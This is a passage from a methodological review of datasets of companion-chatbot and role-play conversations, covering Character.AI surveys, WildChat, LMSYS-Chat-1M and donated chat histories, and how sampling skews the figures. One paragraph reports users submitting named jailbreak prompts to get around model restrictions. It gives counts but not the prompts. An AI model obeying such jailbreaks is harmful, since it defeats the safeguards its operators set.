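Both collections have gaps. Kieserman and colleagues noticed that the site map left out popular characters based on real people such as Elon Musk, and on franchises such as Harry Potter. They expanded their collection to creators' pages to reduce the problem. Lee and Joseph lost most of the 193,570 characters with very long greetings to a bug, and also left greetings of more than 500 letters out of their analysis of themes. Neither survey could include private characters. Someone who writes a companion for their own use has little reason to publish it, so both collections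 may be missing the characters most like a personal companion.

### Why counting cards differs from counting use

Most characters attract little attention. In Kieserman and colleagues' random sample of Character.AI characters, the median was 796 interactions per character. The median was 20,230.5 in the list curated by Character.AI, about 25 times higher, and about 28.8 million among the most popular characters, or 36,000 times higher. A researcher who used only the site map would have greatly overestimated how busy ordinary characters are.

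Use is also very concentrated. In the earlier survey by Lee and Joseph, 1.6% of characters accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. Counting cards weights every character equally, including those that creators abandoned after a test or used to ask for character requests or advertise their social media accounts in the greeting. If interactions are counted instead, a small group of popular characters gets most of the weight.

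Counting cards and counting interactions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 16 of 1,000 characters receive 80% of the interactions. If those 16 had the same mix of content as the popular group in the table, and the other 984 had the same mix as the random sample, fandom characters would make up 57% of the cards but only about 43% of the interactions. Violent or abusive themes would appear in 12% of cards and 20% of interactions. The example shows only that a type of character can account for most cards but a minority of interactions. Its figures are not estimates for Character.AI, because it combines two surveys and the popular group represents a much smaller share of characters than the top 1.6%.

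One problem with weighting by interactions is that researchers interpret Character.AI's counter differently. Kieserman and colleagues define an interaction as an exchange of messages, while Lee and Joseph treat the figures as numbers of separate chats. The median character's 796 interactions would amount to about 40 sessions of the average length in PIPPA under the first interpretation, and 796 sessions under the second. The figures can't be turned into session lengths until someone establishes what the counter measures.

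The counter also gives a running total, so an old character may rank above a new one that more people currently use. The total doesn't show whether many people tried a character briefly or a few returned every night, which is an important difference for research on dependence.

Sampling can also distort the weights. Lee and Joseph collected at most five random characters from each creator, although the ten most-followed creators had each made between 100 and 700. This cap stops a few prolific creators from dominating a count of cards, but it misses most of their characters, including some that may be heavily used.

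These limits also apply to harmful characters. Kieserman and colleagues came across a character described as a paedophile and reported it to Character.AI, which had not removed it several months later. The site's keyword filter had evidently missed it, but the card doesn't indicate how many people sought the character out. Even a survey that found a thousand harmful cards wouldn't establish how many people sought them out unless it also measured their use.

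### Do hobbyist cards resemble mainstream ones?

Character cards move between hobbyist tools and mainstream apps. SillyTavern can import a character from a file or a web address, and Pygmalion's community shared instructions for copying characters from Character.AI. The basic parts of a character are similar enough that the same greeting can work in both. Some hobbyist cards are therefore probably mainstream characters under the same name, perhaps with extra instructions.

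SillyTavern and Character.AI cards probably differ most in length and detail. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% of Character.AI characters had a long description and 4% had a definition. About 85% of the greetings they analysed had 500 letters or fewer, or about 100 words at most. Many Character.AI cards are therefore little more than a name and a short opening scene, and the model has to generate the rest.

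Hobbyist tools encourage more planning. SillyTavern displays each card's token count, and its developers describe it as a front end for power users. JanitorAI, a hosted site whose creators face similar limits, recommends keeping the permanent parts of a character under 2,500 tokens. That is roughly 10,000 characters of text, 20 times the limit for a Character.AI description. A recommended maximum doesn't show how long the typical card is, but creators who need this advice are already writing a lot.

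Sexual content is likely to differ too, because Character.AI blocks some words on its cards and filters its chatbots' replies. A creator there may only hint at a scene that a hobbyist would spell out. Classifiers would then find more explicit cards in hobbyist collections even if both groups of users wanted the same content.

Neither large survey tested these expectations, because both covered only Character.AI. A proper comparison would take random samples from a hobbyist card library and from Character.AI in the same months, and apply one set of definitions to both. Half of the material is already available, because Kieserman and colleagues published their definitions and both groups offer their data to other researchers on request. Measuring use would be harder, because a card library can count downloads but not what happens in SillyTavern afterwards. A card that someone downloaded and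 never opened would count the same as one they talked to for a year.

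## Role-play in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M ran free chat sites and kept the conversations of everyone who accepted the terms. Users agreed to publication before they typed anything, so they couldn't pick out their best chats afterwards, whereas PIPPA's contributors handed over chats they had already had. But the sites offered general-purpose models with no characters to choose from, and they attracted people with particular reasons to avoid the ordinary apps.

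### Two free chat sites

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat from two chatbots they hosted on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors could use the chatbots for free without an account after accepting a data-sharing agreement and confirming a second message. The first release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Each conversation includes a country and a scrambled IP address, so researchers can link chats that probably have the same author. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025.

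*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a site that offered 25 models. Visitors could talk to a single model (by default Vicuna, an open model), compare two models side by side, or use the "battle" mode of Chatbot Arena, in which two anonymous models answer the same message and the user picks the better reply. Users consented through the site's terms of use. The site required no registration, and the published records have no user identifier. Zheng and colleagues counted 210,479 IP addresses, but outsiders can't tell which conversations came from the same address.

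Both papers count a user's message and the model's reply as one turn. WildChat's average of 2.5 turns is therefore about five messages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M's average of 2.0 is four. About 59% of WildChat conversations end after one turn, and only 3.7% go beyond ten.

### Why people did or didn't role-play there

Anonymity was probably WildChat's main attraction for people who wanted erotic fiction. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people used WildChat to hide what they were doing, since OpenAI could not ban the address of someone who reached its models through another site. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) add that the service may have appealed to people with little money and to those in countries where ChatGPT is banned.

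Some users entered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of jailbreaks circulating online. Among these, 211 users submitted "Narotica" 3,903 times, and 88 users submitted "EroticaChan" 883 times.

Model refusals were an obstacle to role-play. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) estimate that the models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts in WildChat-4.8M, compared with 1.9% of other story prompts. Having to agree to the publication of their chats may have put off other users, although Gupta and colleagues wonder how many read the agreement. Other services were better suited to people who wanted to talk to the same character every evening.

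Chatbot Arena's battle mode suits role-play even less, because two anonymous models answer every message. Conversations in an earlier Arena collection average 1.2 exchanges, against 2.0 for LMSYS-Chat-1M as a whole. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *Clio* (2024) compares conversations with Anthropic's Claude to LMSYS-Chat-1M and finds that the LMSYS data has a larger share of prompts that test a model's limits, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Someone who types an obscene request to see whether the model will refuse may have no interest in the scene, so these prompts are poor evidence of what role-players want.

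### 34% of conversations, or 7%

Gupta and colleagues counted the fiction in WildChat in detail. They started with the 573,453 English conversations in the first release and excluded those with phrases that usually signal non-fiction, such as "cover letter" and "github". They then gave OpenAI's o4-mini the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked it whether the user wanted fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit content. To check its answers, the three researchers labelled a random sample of 300 conversations themselves.

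| Label | Conversations | Share of all | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 34% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Fan fiction | 95,450 | 17% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sexually explicit | 57,724 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the researchers agreed with, and recall is the share of the researchers' positive cases that the model found.

About 27% of the fiction was explicit, and nine in ten explicit conversations were also fiction. The true explicit share is probably higher than 10%, because the model missed almost a third of the explicit conversations in the sample. Adjusting for these misses and for false positives gives about 12%. That estimate is rough, since a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 explicit conversations. The model also read only the opening exchanges, so it would have missed a role-play that became sexual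 in the tenth exchange.

Two per cent of the users in the fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses that sent similar prompts from the same state, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. If that estimate covers only the fiction subset, which seems likely because WildChat has 204,736 addresses in total, about 200 people held more than 156,000 conversations, or over 700 each.

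The most prolific user began almost the same scene thousands of times over several months. In it, a pregnant character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour at school. Characters from that game appear in 11.5% of the fiction conversations, but the game ranks far lower when each user contributes only one conversation.

Fiction as a whole falls from 34% to 7.1% under the same rule. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose 98 people hold ten conversations each, and 49 of those 980 conversations are fiction. Two more people hold 220 each, all fiction, so fiction makes up 489 of the 1,420 conversations, or 34%. Drawing one conversation at random from each person would yield, on average, about five fiction conversations from the first 98 people and two from the others, or 7% of the 100 drawn.

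Both figures are correct. A conversation picked at random from the whole dataset has a 34% chance of being fiction, which matters to anyone who trains a model on WildChat or moderates a similar service. The chance falls to 7.1% if a user is picked first and then one of that user's conversations, so this figure better reflects what an ordinary visitor was doing.

The share of users who ever asked for fiction is a third figure, which the other two don't determine. In the example, the 49 fiction conversations could have come from 49 different people or from five, so that share could be as high as 51% or as low as 7%.

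Keeping only one conversation per user is a serious problem for research on companion apps, because it discards nearly everything written by heavy users, the people most at risk of dependence. But keeping every conversation produces a result that mostly reflects the tastes of about 200 people. A cap of, say, 20 conversations per user would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the researcher also reports the uncapped figure. Researchers can't limit conversations per user in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its records don't identify users.

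### How much of the fiction is role-play?

Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition of fiction, covering anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". Their example of a fiction request is a user asking what would have happened if Arya, a character in *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady. The definition includes role-play, but also scripts, alternate histories and ordinary short stories. Even the scene from *Doki Doki Literature Club!* isn't role-play in the companion-app sense, because the user wrote lines for several characters and left the model to continue, but didn't play any of them, and none of the characters spoke to the user.

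Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 5,000 WildChat conversations into 21 tasks, one of which was role-playing. Erotic content was common in role-play, as it was in stories and jailbreaks. They also had a category for general chitchat, which might have captured some companionship without a fictional scenario, but they dropped it because GPT-4's labels were too often wrong.

Deshmukh and colleagues define role-play as a back-and-forth exchange in which the model acts as a character and addresses the user as another character, which is a more useful definition for this purpose. They found 275,635 story prompts in WildChat-4.8M, or 10.8% of English prompts with at least 20 words. That share is well below 34%, partly because they defined a story more narrowly and counted prompts rather than conversations.

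Deshmukh and colleagues then looked at how users revised these prompts. Role-play accounts for 14,543 of 165,846 edits, or about 9%, compared with 65% for prose and 26% for scripts. These figures can't be converted into shares of conversations, because users who revise a lot contribute more edits. The method also leaves out a good deal of role-play. They told their classifier to reject role-play that was not itself a story, and the 20-word minimum excludes short in-character replies like the five-word message that opens PIPPA's printed example.

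*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer figure for role-play, based on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had requested copies under European data protection law. In this collection of 138,231 conversations, called InVivoGPT, role-play was the third most common topic at 6.4%, after health and finance. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o assigned the topics and was right about 70% of the time in a check of 50 conversations. It is also a share of conversations rather than of users, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of it, as they do in WildChat.

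The share of role-play was almost three times as high with GPT-4o as with GPT-3.5. WildChat's first release ended just before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it may not include most of that growth.

The same study separates role-play from companionship. Participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of exchanges. Role-play was the topic of 43.3% of companion conversations, and mental health of another 24.3%. Extracting only the role-play from a general chatbot's logs would therefore miss more than half of the companion-style conversations, including those in which people talk about a bad week without giving the chatbot a character.

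### Early counts of sexual content

Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics. Five were about coding and software, and three covered unsafe subjects. They first removed prompts with fewer than 32 characters or more than 1,536, which probably excluded a lot of role-play. "I take her hand and smile" has 25 characters, and a detailed opening scene can easily exceed the upper limit.

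OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of the million LMSYS conversations, including 33,968 (3.4% of the total) for sexual content. The sexual conversations were spread very unevenly across models. Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the default model, handled only 3% of all conversations but at least 18% of the sexual ones. The tool flagged something the user wrote in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, compared with 3% for the default model. A small group of users may have discovered that the larger model wrote better erotica, but nobody can check this without user identifiers.

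In WildChat, the same tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, and 88.5% of those were sexual, or about 5.4% of all user messages. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 LMSYS conversations, where it flagged 3.08% of user messages.

These counts are now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed. When Zhao and colleagues added a second tool, at least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages in WildChat, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Neither tool distinguishes a sexual role-play from a sexual story.

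WildChat's toxicity labels still affect research because people use them to clean the data. Of the story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues found in the later release, 43.5% were explicit. Keeping only the prompts labeled non-toxic would remove about 79% of the explicit ones but leave around 25,000. The cleaned data would seriously understate sexual role-play and would still be unsafe to show to children.

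### Shorter conversations than on ChatGPT

Karnam and colleagues compared the chat histories donated to them with WildChat-4.8M. They count a prompt and its answer as one turn, so the table doubles their turn counts to give message counts.

| Collection | Average messages per conversation |
|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | 3.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4 |
| WildChat, first release | 5 |
| WildChat-4.8M, 300 heavy users | 5.2 |
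| Donated ChatGPT histories | 12 |
| PIPPA | 40 |

Each ChatGPT participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so they were not typical users. The 300 heavy WildChat users in the table met the same conditions, but their conversations were less than half as long as those of the ChatGPT participants.

Much of the difference probably comes from how people used the two services. Deshmukh and colleagues traced revised prompts back to earlier versions and found that 94.2% of the earlier versions were in a different conversation. WildChat users tended to open a new chat and paste in an altered prompt, so someone who spent an evening on one story might appear in the data as 30 short conversations. The donated ChatGPT conversations spanned 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for WildChat's heavy users, which suggests that people on ChatGPT often returned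 to old conversations. A WildChat conversation is often only part of what a companion app would store as one session.

Deshmukh and colleagues partly corrected for this by grouping versions of the same prompt. The median group had three prompts and the largest had 1,811. Among groups with at least five prompts, those that began as role-play varied most in size and included the most extreme cases. Researchers comparing WildChat with a companion app should group prompts this way before measuring length.

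Automated requests also shorten the average conversation in WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found large bursts of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, and mostly limited their analysis to conversations before September 2024. They compared WildChat's users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's most active ones.

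WildChat and Copilot differed most clearly in creative writing. Among people active for ten days or fewer, it made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. Even among Copilot's most active users, the share was only 6.4%. A few very prolific writers don't explain this gap, because Hicke and Tomlinson had already removed every address with more than 161 conversations. Small talk made up 2.4% of conversations among the less active users of both services, so those on WildChat were apparently no more likely to want company.

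The donated histories would be a better source than WildChat for many purposes, because donors mostly wrote their chats without expecting researchers to read them, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that theirs might be published. But Karnam and colleagues do not share the data and plan to delete it within three years of finishing the research, so of the two, only WildChat is available to other researchers.

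### What companion apps add

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M had no character cards. A user who wanted the model to play a jealous boyfriend had to describe him in the first message of every conversation. A persona in WildChat usually lasts a few messages, so the data can't show how people treat a character they have known for months.

The chatbots had no memory between conversations either, and without accounts the sites could not reliably recognise returning users, so people had to repeat personal details in each new conversation. Some users worked around this by carrying text forward themselves. The *Doki Doki Literature Club!* writer often added part of a reply to the next prompt. A message labelled as the user's can therefore contain the model's writing, and an analyst studying users' language should first remove any text that matches an earlier reply.

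Without a greeting, users have to ask for the opening scene themselves, and they often do so in detail. The median opening prompt in the fiction conversations is 103 words long. Apart from copied jailbreaks, these prompts are better evidence of what people want from a story than replies to someone else's greeting. They can't be used to study how a greeting draws a hesitant user into a scene they would not have requested.

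Neither site tried to build attachment to a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues encouraged return visits with a competition between models and regular leaderboard updates. Some WildChat users returned for months anyway, so the data can help with research on compulsive story-making. Gupta and colleagues think that many of these users enjoyed seeing the same story end in different ways. However, attachment to a story, unlike attachment to a companion, gives a user no reason to feel guilty about leaving.

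### Conversations shared by link

Newer collections contain conversations that people made public through an assistant's "share" button. The largest one here, *sharetrawl* (2026), extends an earlier dataset called ShareChat. By September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine assistants, including 114,198 from ChatGPT and 80,297 from Grok. More than 100,000 date from 2026, so it covers newer models than WildChat does. The conversations average about ten messages and took place in the assistants' own apps rather than on a research site.

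Chats that people choose to share differ from those collected through anonymous access. *sharetrawl*'s maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Their classifiers labelled only 1,921 conversations, or 0.8%, as sexual. That label is for harmful content, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% of WildChat conversations that Gupta and colleagues classed as explicit, but few people would want to post a link to their own erotic role-play. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar pattern in ShareGPT, an older collection of shared chats, where explanations, information requests and coding were all much more common than in WildChat. Shared links are useful for checking how current assistants respond when asked to play a character, but none of the nine services in *sharetrawl* is a companion app.

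## Conversations that companion-app users gave to researchers

Some companion apps let users download their chat histories, and several hundred users have given copies to researchers. These donated chats are the closest available benchmark for the hobbyist logs, because they come from the apps themselves and the donors were not trying to build a replacement chatbot. But donors choose whether to take part and may withhold some chats, so the benchmark has selection bias too.

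### Chats from 237 Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, recruited Character.AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants were all adults, and had to be native English speakers in the US who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 met the criteria and 1,131 finished the survey, which paid $4. The team offered another $20 for chat histories, and 237 people (21%) accepted, contributing 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages.

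The entry rules excluded people who left Character.AI within a few weeks and people who had only talked to one or two characters. The second exclusion is a drawback for research on attachment, because someone devoted to a single companion would not have qualified. Half of the participants had used the app for more than a year. On average, their answers about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes".

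Donors exported their chats with a Chrome extension the team had written. They chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages before uploading the file. A chat may therefore be missing the parts that were sexual or distressing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the procedure also skewed the sample towards people who are comfortable with technology.

Each donor contributed about 20 sessions and 1,960 messages on average. The donated sessions average about 100 messages, compared with about 40 in PIPPA. Both projects count a session from the character's greeting, so the figures are more comparable than most. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the donated sessions as "active", and if they left out chats that users opened and abandoned, that would raise the average. The average also doesn't show whether a few very long sessions account for most of the messages, as they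 do in PIPPA.

The study covers November 2022 to January 2025, which overlaps with PIPPA's collection period, and also includes chats with later Character.AI models. The team keeps the chats on secure servers that only its members can access, so other researchers can compare their results with the published figures but can't run the same classifier on both sets of chats.

### What people came for and what they wrote

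Only 11.8% of the survey participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They could give one answer, and the other options included entertainment, productivity and curiosity. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to describe their relationship with chatbots in a few words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

Emotional or social support appeared in 80.3% of donated chat sessions, romantic role-play in 68.0%, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. A session can have several themes. Among donors who used the app mainly for entertainment, about 80% had at least one conversation involving emotional support, and 79% had at least one involving romance.

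People can evidently have companion-like conversations without thinking of themselves as looking for a companion. This helps the case for hobbyist logs, because a PIPPA contributor who came for an adventure story may have written much the same things as a Character.AI user who would tick "entertainment" on a survey. It also makes a survey question about people's main purpose a poor way to decide whose chats count as companionship.

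The 80.3% figure is easy to misread, though, because the session summaries don't always show whether users were speaking as themselves or as a character. A language model, Llama 3-70B, summarised each session, and GPT-4o then sorted the summaries into themes. One published example of "emotional and social support" describes a user asking a wise being for help with carrying on a legacy and playing their part in a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy character's problem. Another describes someone talking to a therapist chatbot about depression, which may well be the user's own problem. In an example of dark role-play, the user explains how they make and sell methamphetamine, and it is unclear from the summary whether they were playing a drug dealer.

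Three annotators checked the labels and agreed with 97% of the summaries they reviewed and 93% of the classifications into companionship and other types of use. To check the themes, annotators looked at five summaries from one theme and one from another, and they identified the odd one out 93.3% of the time. This shows that the themes are distinct, but it doesn't test whether a plea for comfort came from the user or from the user's character.

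The same uncertainty affects the study's most alarming figures. Among conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. These percentages don't apply to Character.AI chats as a whole.

Two published results can't both be right as written. Zhang and colleagues report that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but also that only 47.8% of those who hadn't named companionship as their main purpose had one. If about 11.8% of donors named companionship, as in the whole sample, the overall share could be no higher than about 54% (11.8% plus 47.8% of the remaining 88.2%). The 47.8% may be a share of conversations rather than of people.

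### Who agrees to donate

Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression to compare donors with people who completed only the survey. This method estimates how each characteristic affects the odds of donating when the others stay the same. Single people had about 49% higher odds of donating than people in relationships. Long-time users and those who found it easier to confide in chatbots were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely. Naming companionship as the main purpose made no detectable difference.

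The donated chats therefore probably contain more personal disclosure and more unhappiness than a random sample of the participants' chats would. PIPPA may underrepresent both, because its contributors knew their chats could become public, whereas Zhang and colleagues promised to keep the donated chats private.

The paper contradicts itself on intensity of use. The regression table gives a coefficient of −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38), which means that heavier users were less likely to donate. The table's caption has the same interpretation, but in the text, Zhang and colleagues write that donors had higher intensity. Both statements could be true if the text described simple averages. People who confide more might also use the app more, so donors could be heavier users overall but lighter users than non-donors who confide just as much. However, the text cites the regression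 as its evidence, so a wording error seems more likely.

A later survey gives the negative coefficient some support. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,182 Character.AI users under the same entry rules and invited them back after about a year. Only 439 returned, partly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. The table compares who donated chats with who returned. A positive number means that people with that characteristic were more likely to donate or return.

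| Characteristic | Donated chats | Returned after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longer use of Character.AI | 0.25 | 0.05 (unclear) |
| Single | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Greater self-disclosure | 0.38 | 0.16 (unclear) |
| Companionship as main purpose | −0.02 (unclear) | 0.11 (unclear) |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| More intensive use | −0.57 | −0.46 |

"Unclear" marks results whose confidence interval includes zero. The two analyses scale some characteristics differently, so only the signs are comparable.

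In both cases, heavier users and happier users were less likely to do the extra task. But the average answers in the two samples were almost identical, and the samples probably overlap, so the later survey is not an independent test. Filling in another questionnaire for $10 is also a much smaller favour than sharing private chats.

Neither analysis explains why heavier users would withhold their chats. They may have had more to hide, or some people may have exaggerated their use to qualify for a paid survey and had few chats to donate. A few of the published answers are oddly impersonal for a question about the participant's own life. One describes how "some users" employ chatbots as virtual assistants. If exaggeration was common, the donors may represent real Character.AI users better than the full survey sample does.

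### What the Heckman correction can fix

Zhang and colleagues tried to adjust for these differences with a Heckman correction, a method for estimating relationships when only some people supply the data. In its two-step form, the researcher first uses the whole survey to estimate each person's chance of donating, then analyses the donors alone, adding a variable that reflects how unlikely each was to donate.

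That variable is the inverse Mills ratio, φ(z)/Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the estimated chance of donating and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. A donor with an estimated chance of 50% gets a value of about 0.8, and one with a 10% chance gets about 1.8.

The reasoning is that someone who donated despite a low estimated chance probably had a reason that the survey didn't measure. If people in a crisis were especially willing to share their chats, for example, unlikely donors would tend to have lower well-being than their age, gender and other answers predict. The extra variable accounts for this pattern, so the regression is less likely to misattribute it to the content of their chats.

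The method assumes that the unmeasured reasons for donating and the unmeasured influences on well-being follow a joint normal distribution. It works much better if the researcher knows of something that affects donation but not well-being. For example, a team could randomly vary the bonus it offers people for donating.

Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from gender, age, relationship status and length of use. All four also appear in their well-being regression, so the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. They left intensity, self-disclosure and well-being out of the donation model, although all three predicted donation in their own test.

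The follow-up is stronger in this respect. Zhang and colleagues predicted who would return using those three characteristics and the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. Experienced Prolific workers were much more likely to return, and there is no obvious reason their experience would affect their well-being. But the team acknowledges that the correction can't remove bias from unobserved factors.

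For comparing chat logs, the more serious limit is that the correction applies only to regressions, such as the one linking companionship chats to lower well-being. The 80.3%, 68.0% and 30.7% are uncorrected shares of the donated sessions. The correction also can't account for chats that a donor left out, because it models who donated and not what they chose to share.

### One set of donors, two analyses

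Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American adults who used Character.AI or Replika, the only two major companion apps that let users export their data at the time. Participants received $5 for the survey and $15 for sharing their chats, which also proved that they used the app. Those who preferred not to share their chats could prove it with a screenshot of their companion's avatar.

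More than half of the participants, 167 people, shared chat records. This rate is far higher than the 21% in the Stanford-led study, but the two are not directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues admitted only people who were using Chrome or Firefox on a computer, which the export required, so they had already excluded people who could not donate. They also counted 37 people who sent only screenshots of their chats. Without them, the rate is 43%.

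Two papers analyse these donations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Hwang and colleagues as its source. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey with the same numbers of participants (303) and donors (167), and Hwang and Li are among the paper's co-authors. The two papers almost certainly share donors, so agreement between them shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

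Chu and colleagues wanted to know how chatbots respond to users in distress. They started with 553 transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. The 98 remaining Character.AI transcripts, from 47 people, have a mean of 64 messages and a median of 32. The 47 Replika transcripts, from 45 people, have a mean of 564 and a median of only 30. (A "turn" in this paper is a single message.)

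A few people can dominate even a small collection, as the Replika figures show. The shorter half of the transcripts have at most 30 messages each and together contain less than 3% of the 26,492 Replika messages. Chu and colleagues therefore warn readers to rely on the number of Replika conversations rather than messages. Of the roughly 47,000 turns they report in total, only about 33,000 come from companion apps. The other 14,386 come from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot once a week for four weeks.

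Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs that users relied too heavily on a companion, such as difficulty leaving a conversation or letting the chatbot make important decisions for them. They excluded the 37 people who had sent only screenshots, which left 155 transcripts from 130 people. They then removed 41 transcripts that were entirely story role-play and kept 114, from 110 people. The dataset has 50,001 messages from August 2023 to August 2025.

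The paper reports a mean of 439 messages per user and a median of 47, and presents the mean as a figure for the original 130 users. However, dividing 50,001 messages among 130 users gives a mean of 385, while dividing them among the 114 transcripts the researchers kept gives 439. The published mean therefore seems to describe the transcripts without the role-play.

The two papers' transcript counts don't match either. Chu and colleagues began with 553, and Nguyen and colleagues with 155. Perhaps one team counted each chat separately and the other combined most of a person's chats into one transcript. That would fit the second paper's average of 28 sessions for each of the 63 people with usable dates. If so, the median of 47 messages can't be compared with PIPPA's median of 10, because a transcript could contain several of what PIPPA counts as sessions.

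The dates look unreliable. Among those 63 people, the median chat history covers 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, and the mean is 92 days. At least 32 of the 63 must therefore have a history no longer than the median. Yet Hwang and colleagues report that 139 of their 167 donors supplied records covering more than a month, which leaves only 28 with shorter ones. Some exports may be incomplete or may give many messages nearly the same time.

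### What disappears with the role-play

Both teams had good reasons to remove role-play. If a user writes as a dying knight who begs a healer not to leave him, that isn't evidence that the user depends on the chatbot. But hobbyist logs consist almost entirely of role-play, so the teams removed the part of the donated chats that most resembles those logs.

PIPPA's survival game in a frozen world would probably fail both teams' tests. A researcher who compared all of PIPPA with the 114 transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues kept would find that companion-app users talk more about their own lives and less about monsters, but much of that difference would come from the filter used to select the transcripts.

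Filtering out role-play can also change the results a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of heavy reliance in 72 of the 114 transcripts they kept (63.2%). If none of the 41 role-play transcripts contained such signs, the share among all 155 would be 46%. If all of them did, it would be 73%. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their figure covers role-play, but quoting it as the rate for companion apps in general would imply that it does.

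Chu and colleagues removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts but only 18% of the Replika ones. These figures include very short chats as well as role-play, so they don't measure how much of either group was role-play. Still, the remaining fifth of the Character.AI chats gives a very partial picture of how people use that app. Dropping the shortest chats also raises the median length, as the filters on hobbyist training data do.

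Both rules are hard to apply because sincere conversation can look like storytelling. Chu and colleagues excluded users who wrote as a fictional character from the same invented world as the chatbot. The 14-year-old boy in the best-known lawsuit also wrote as a character, so a reviewer who saw only his early messages might have removed his chats as fiction. Nguyen and colleagues' rule is less likely to exclude chats like his because it removes a transcript only if all of it is storytelling.

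Researchers who want to compare donated chats with hobbyist logs should keep the role-play and label it. They could then compare the role-play in the two sources and report the personal conversations separately. They could instead filter role-play out of both, but that might leave very little of the hobbyist logs.

### Ten long relationships

The donated transcripts contain few complete records of a long relationship. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) provides ten, with 27,218 messages in total. The messages come from a companion app's database, and the ten people agreed to their release. The dataset includes every message they sent, so they could not leave out embarrassing ones. It is the only collection in this section that anyone can download.

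Some of the ten people used the app far more than others. The least active user's history has 115 messages on 9 days spread over about five weeks. The most active user's has 12,627 messages on 95 days, or about 133 per active day. Two people account for 73% of all the messages. If each relationship counts as one session, the mean length is 2,722 messages and the median about 880, far above the figures for any other collection here. Ten people are far too few, though, to represent companion users in general.

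In a random sample of users' messages from the dataset, only 3.4% depended on something outside the current conversation, so for most messages a short log contains what a reader needs to understand them. But when a message did refer further back, the earlier passage was a median of 2,157 messages away. Almost every session in PIPPA is shorter than that, so we can learn very little from PIPPA about how people refer to a long shared history.

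To protect the participants, Behnam and colleagues reworded every message but kept its meaning. They also replaced names and other identifying details consistently and shifted the dates. The dataset is therefore suitable for studying what people talk about and when they refer to the past, but not for studying vocabulary, typing errors or exact message length. In a style comparison with PIPPA, some of the differences would come from the rewording.

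### Posts and screenshots from Reddit

Reddit has far more users' descriptions of companion apps than any donated collection. The Replika forum alone had more than 82,000 members in December 2025, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). But posts usually describe a relationship rather than record a conversation, so they are weaker evidence about chat logs.

Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, analysed 5,504 posts from communities devoted to apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid. He searched for relationship phrases, including "soulmate" and "can't live without". Even so, only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. About a third of all posts were mainly about technical matters, such as bugs, subscriptions and requests for advice.

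Of the posts about the writer's own chatbot, 970 were mainly about the relationship itself. Companionship and romance each accounted for about 46% of these. Sexual content accounted for 8%, or roughly 78 posts, which is 1.4% of the full collection. Three language models assigned the topics and often disagreed, so these figures are uncertain.

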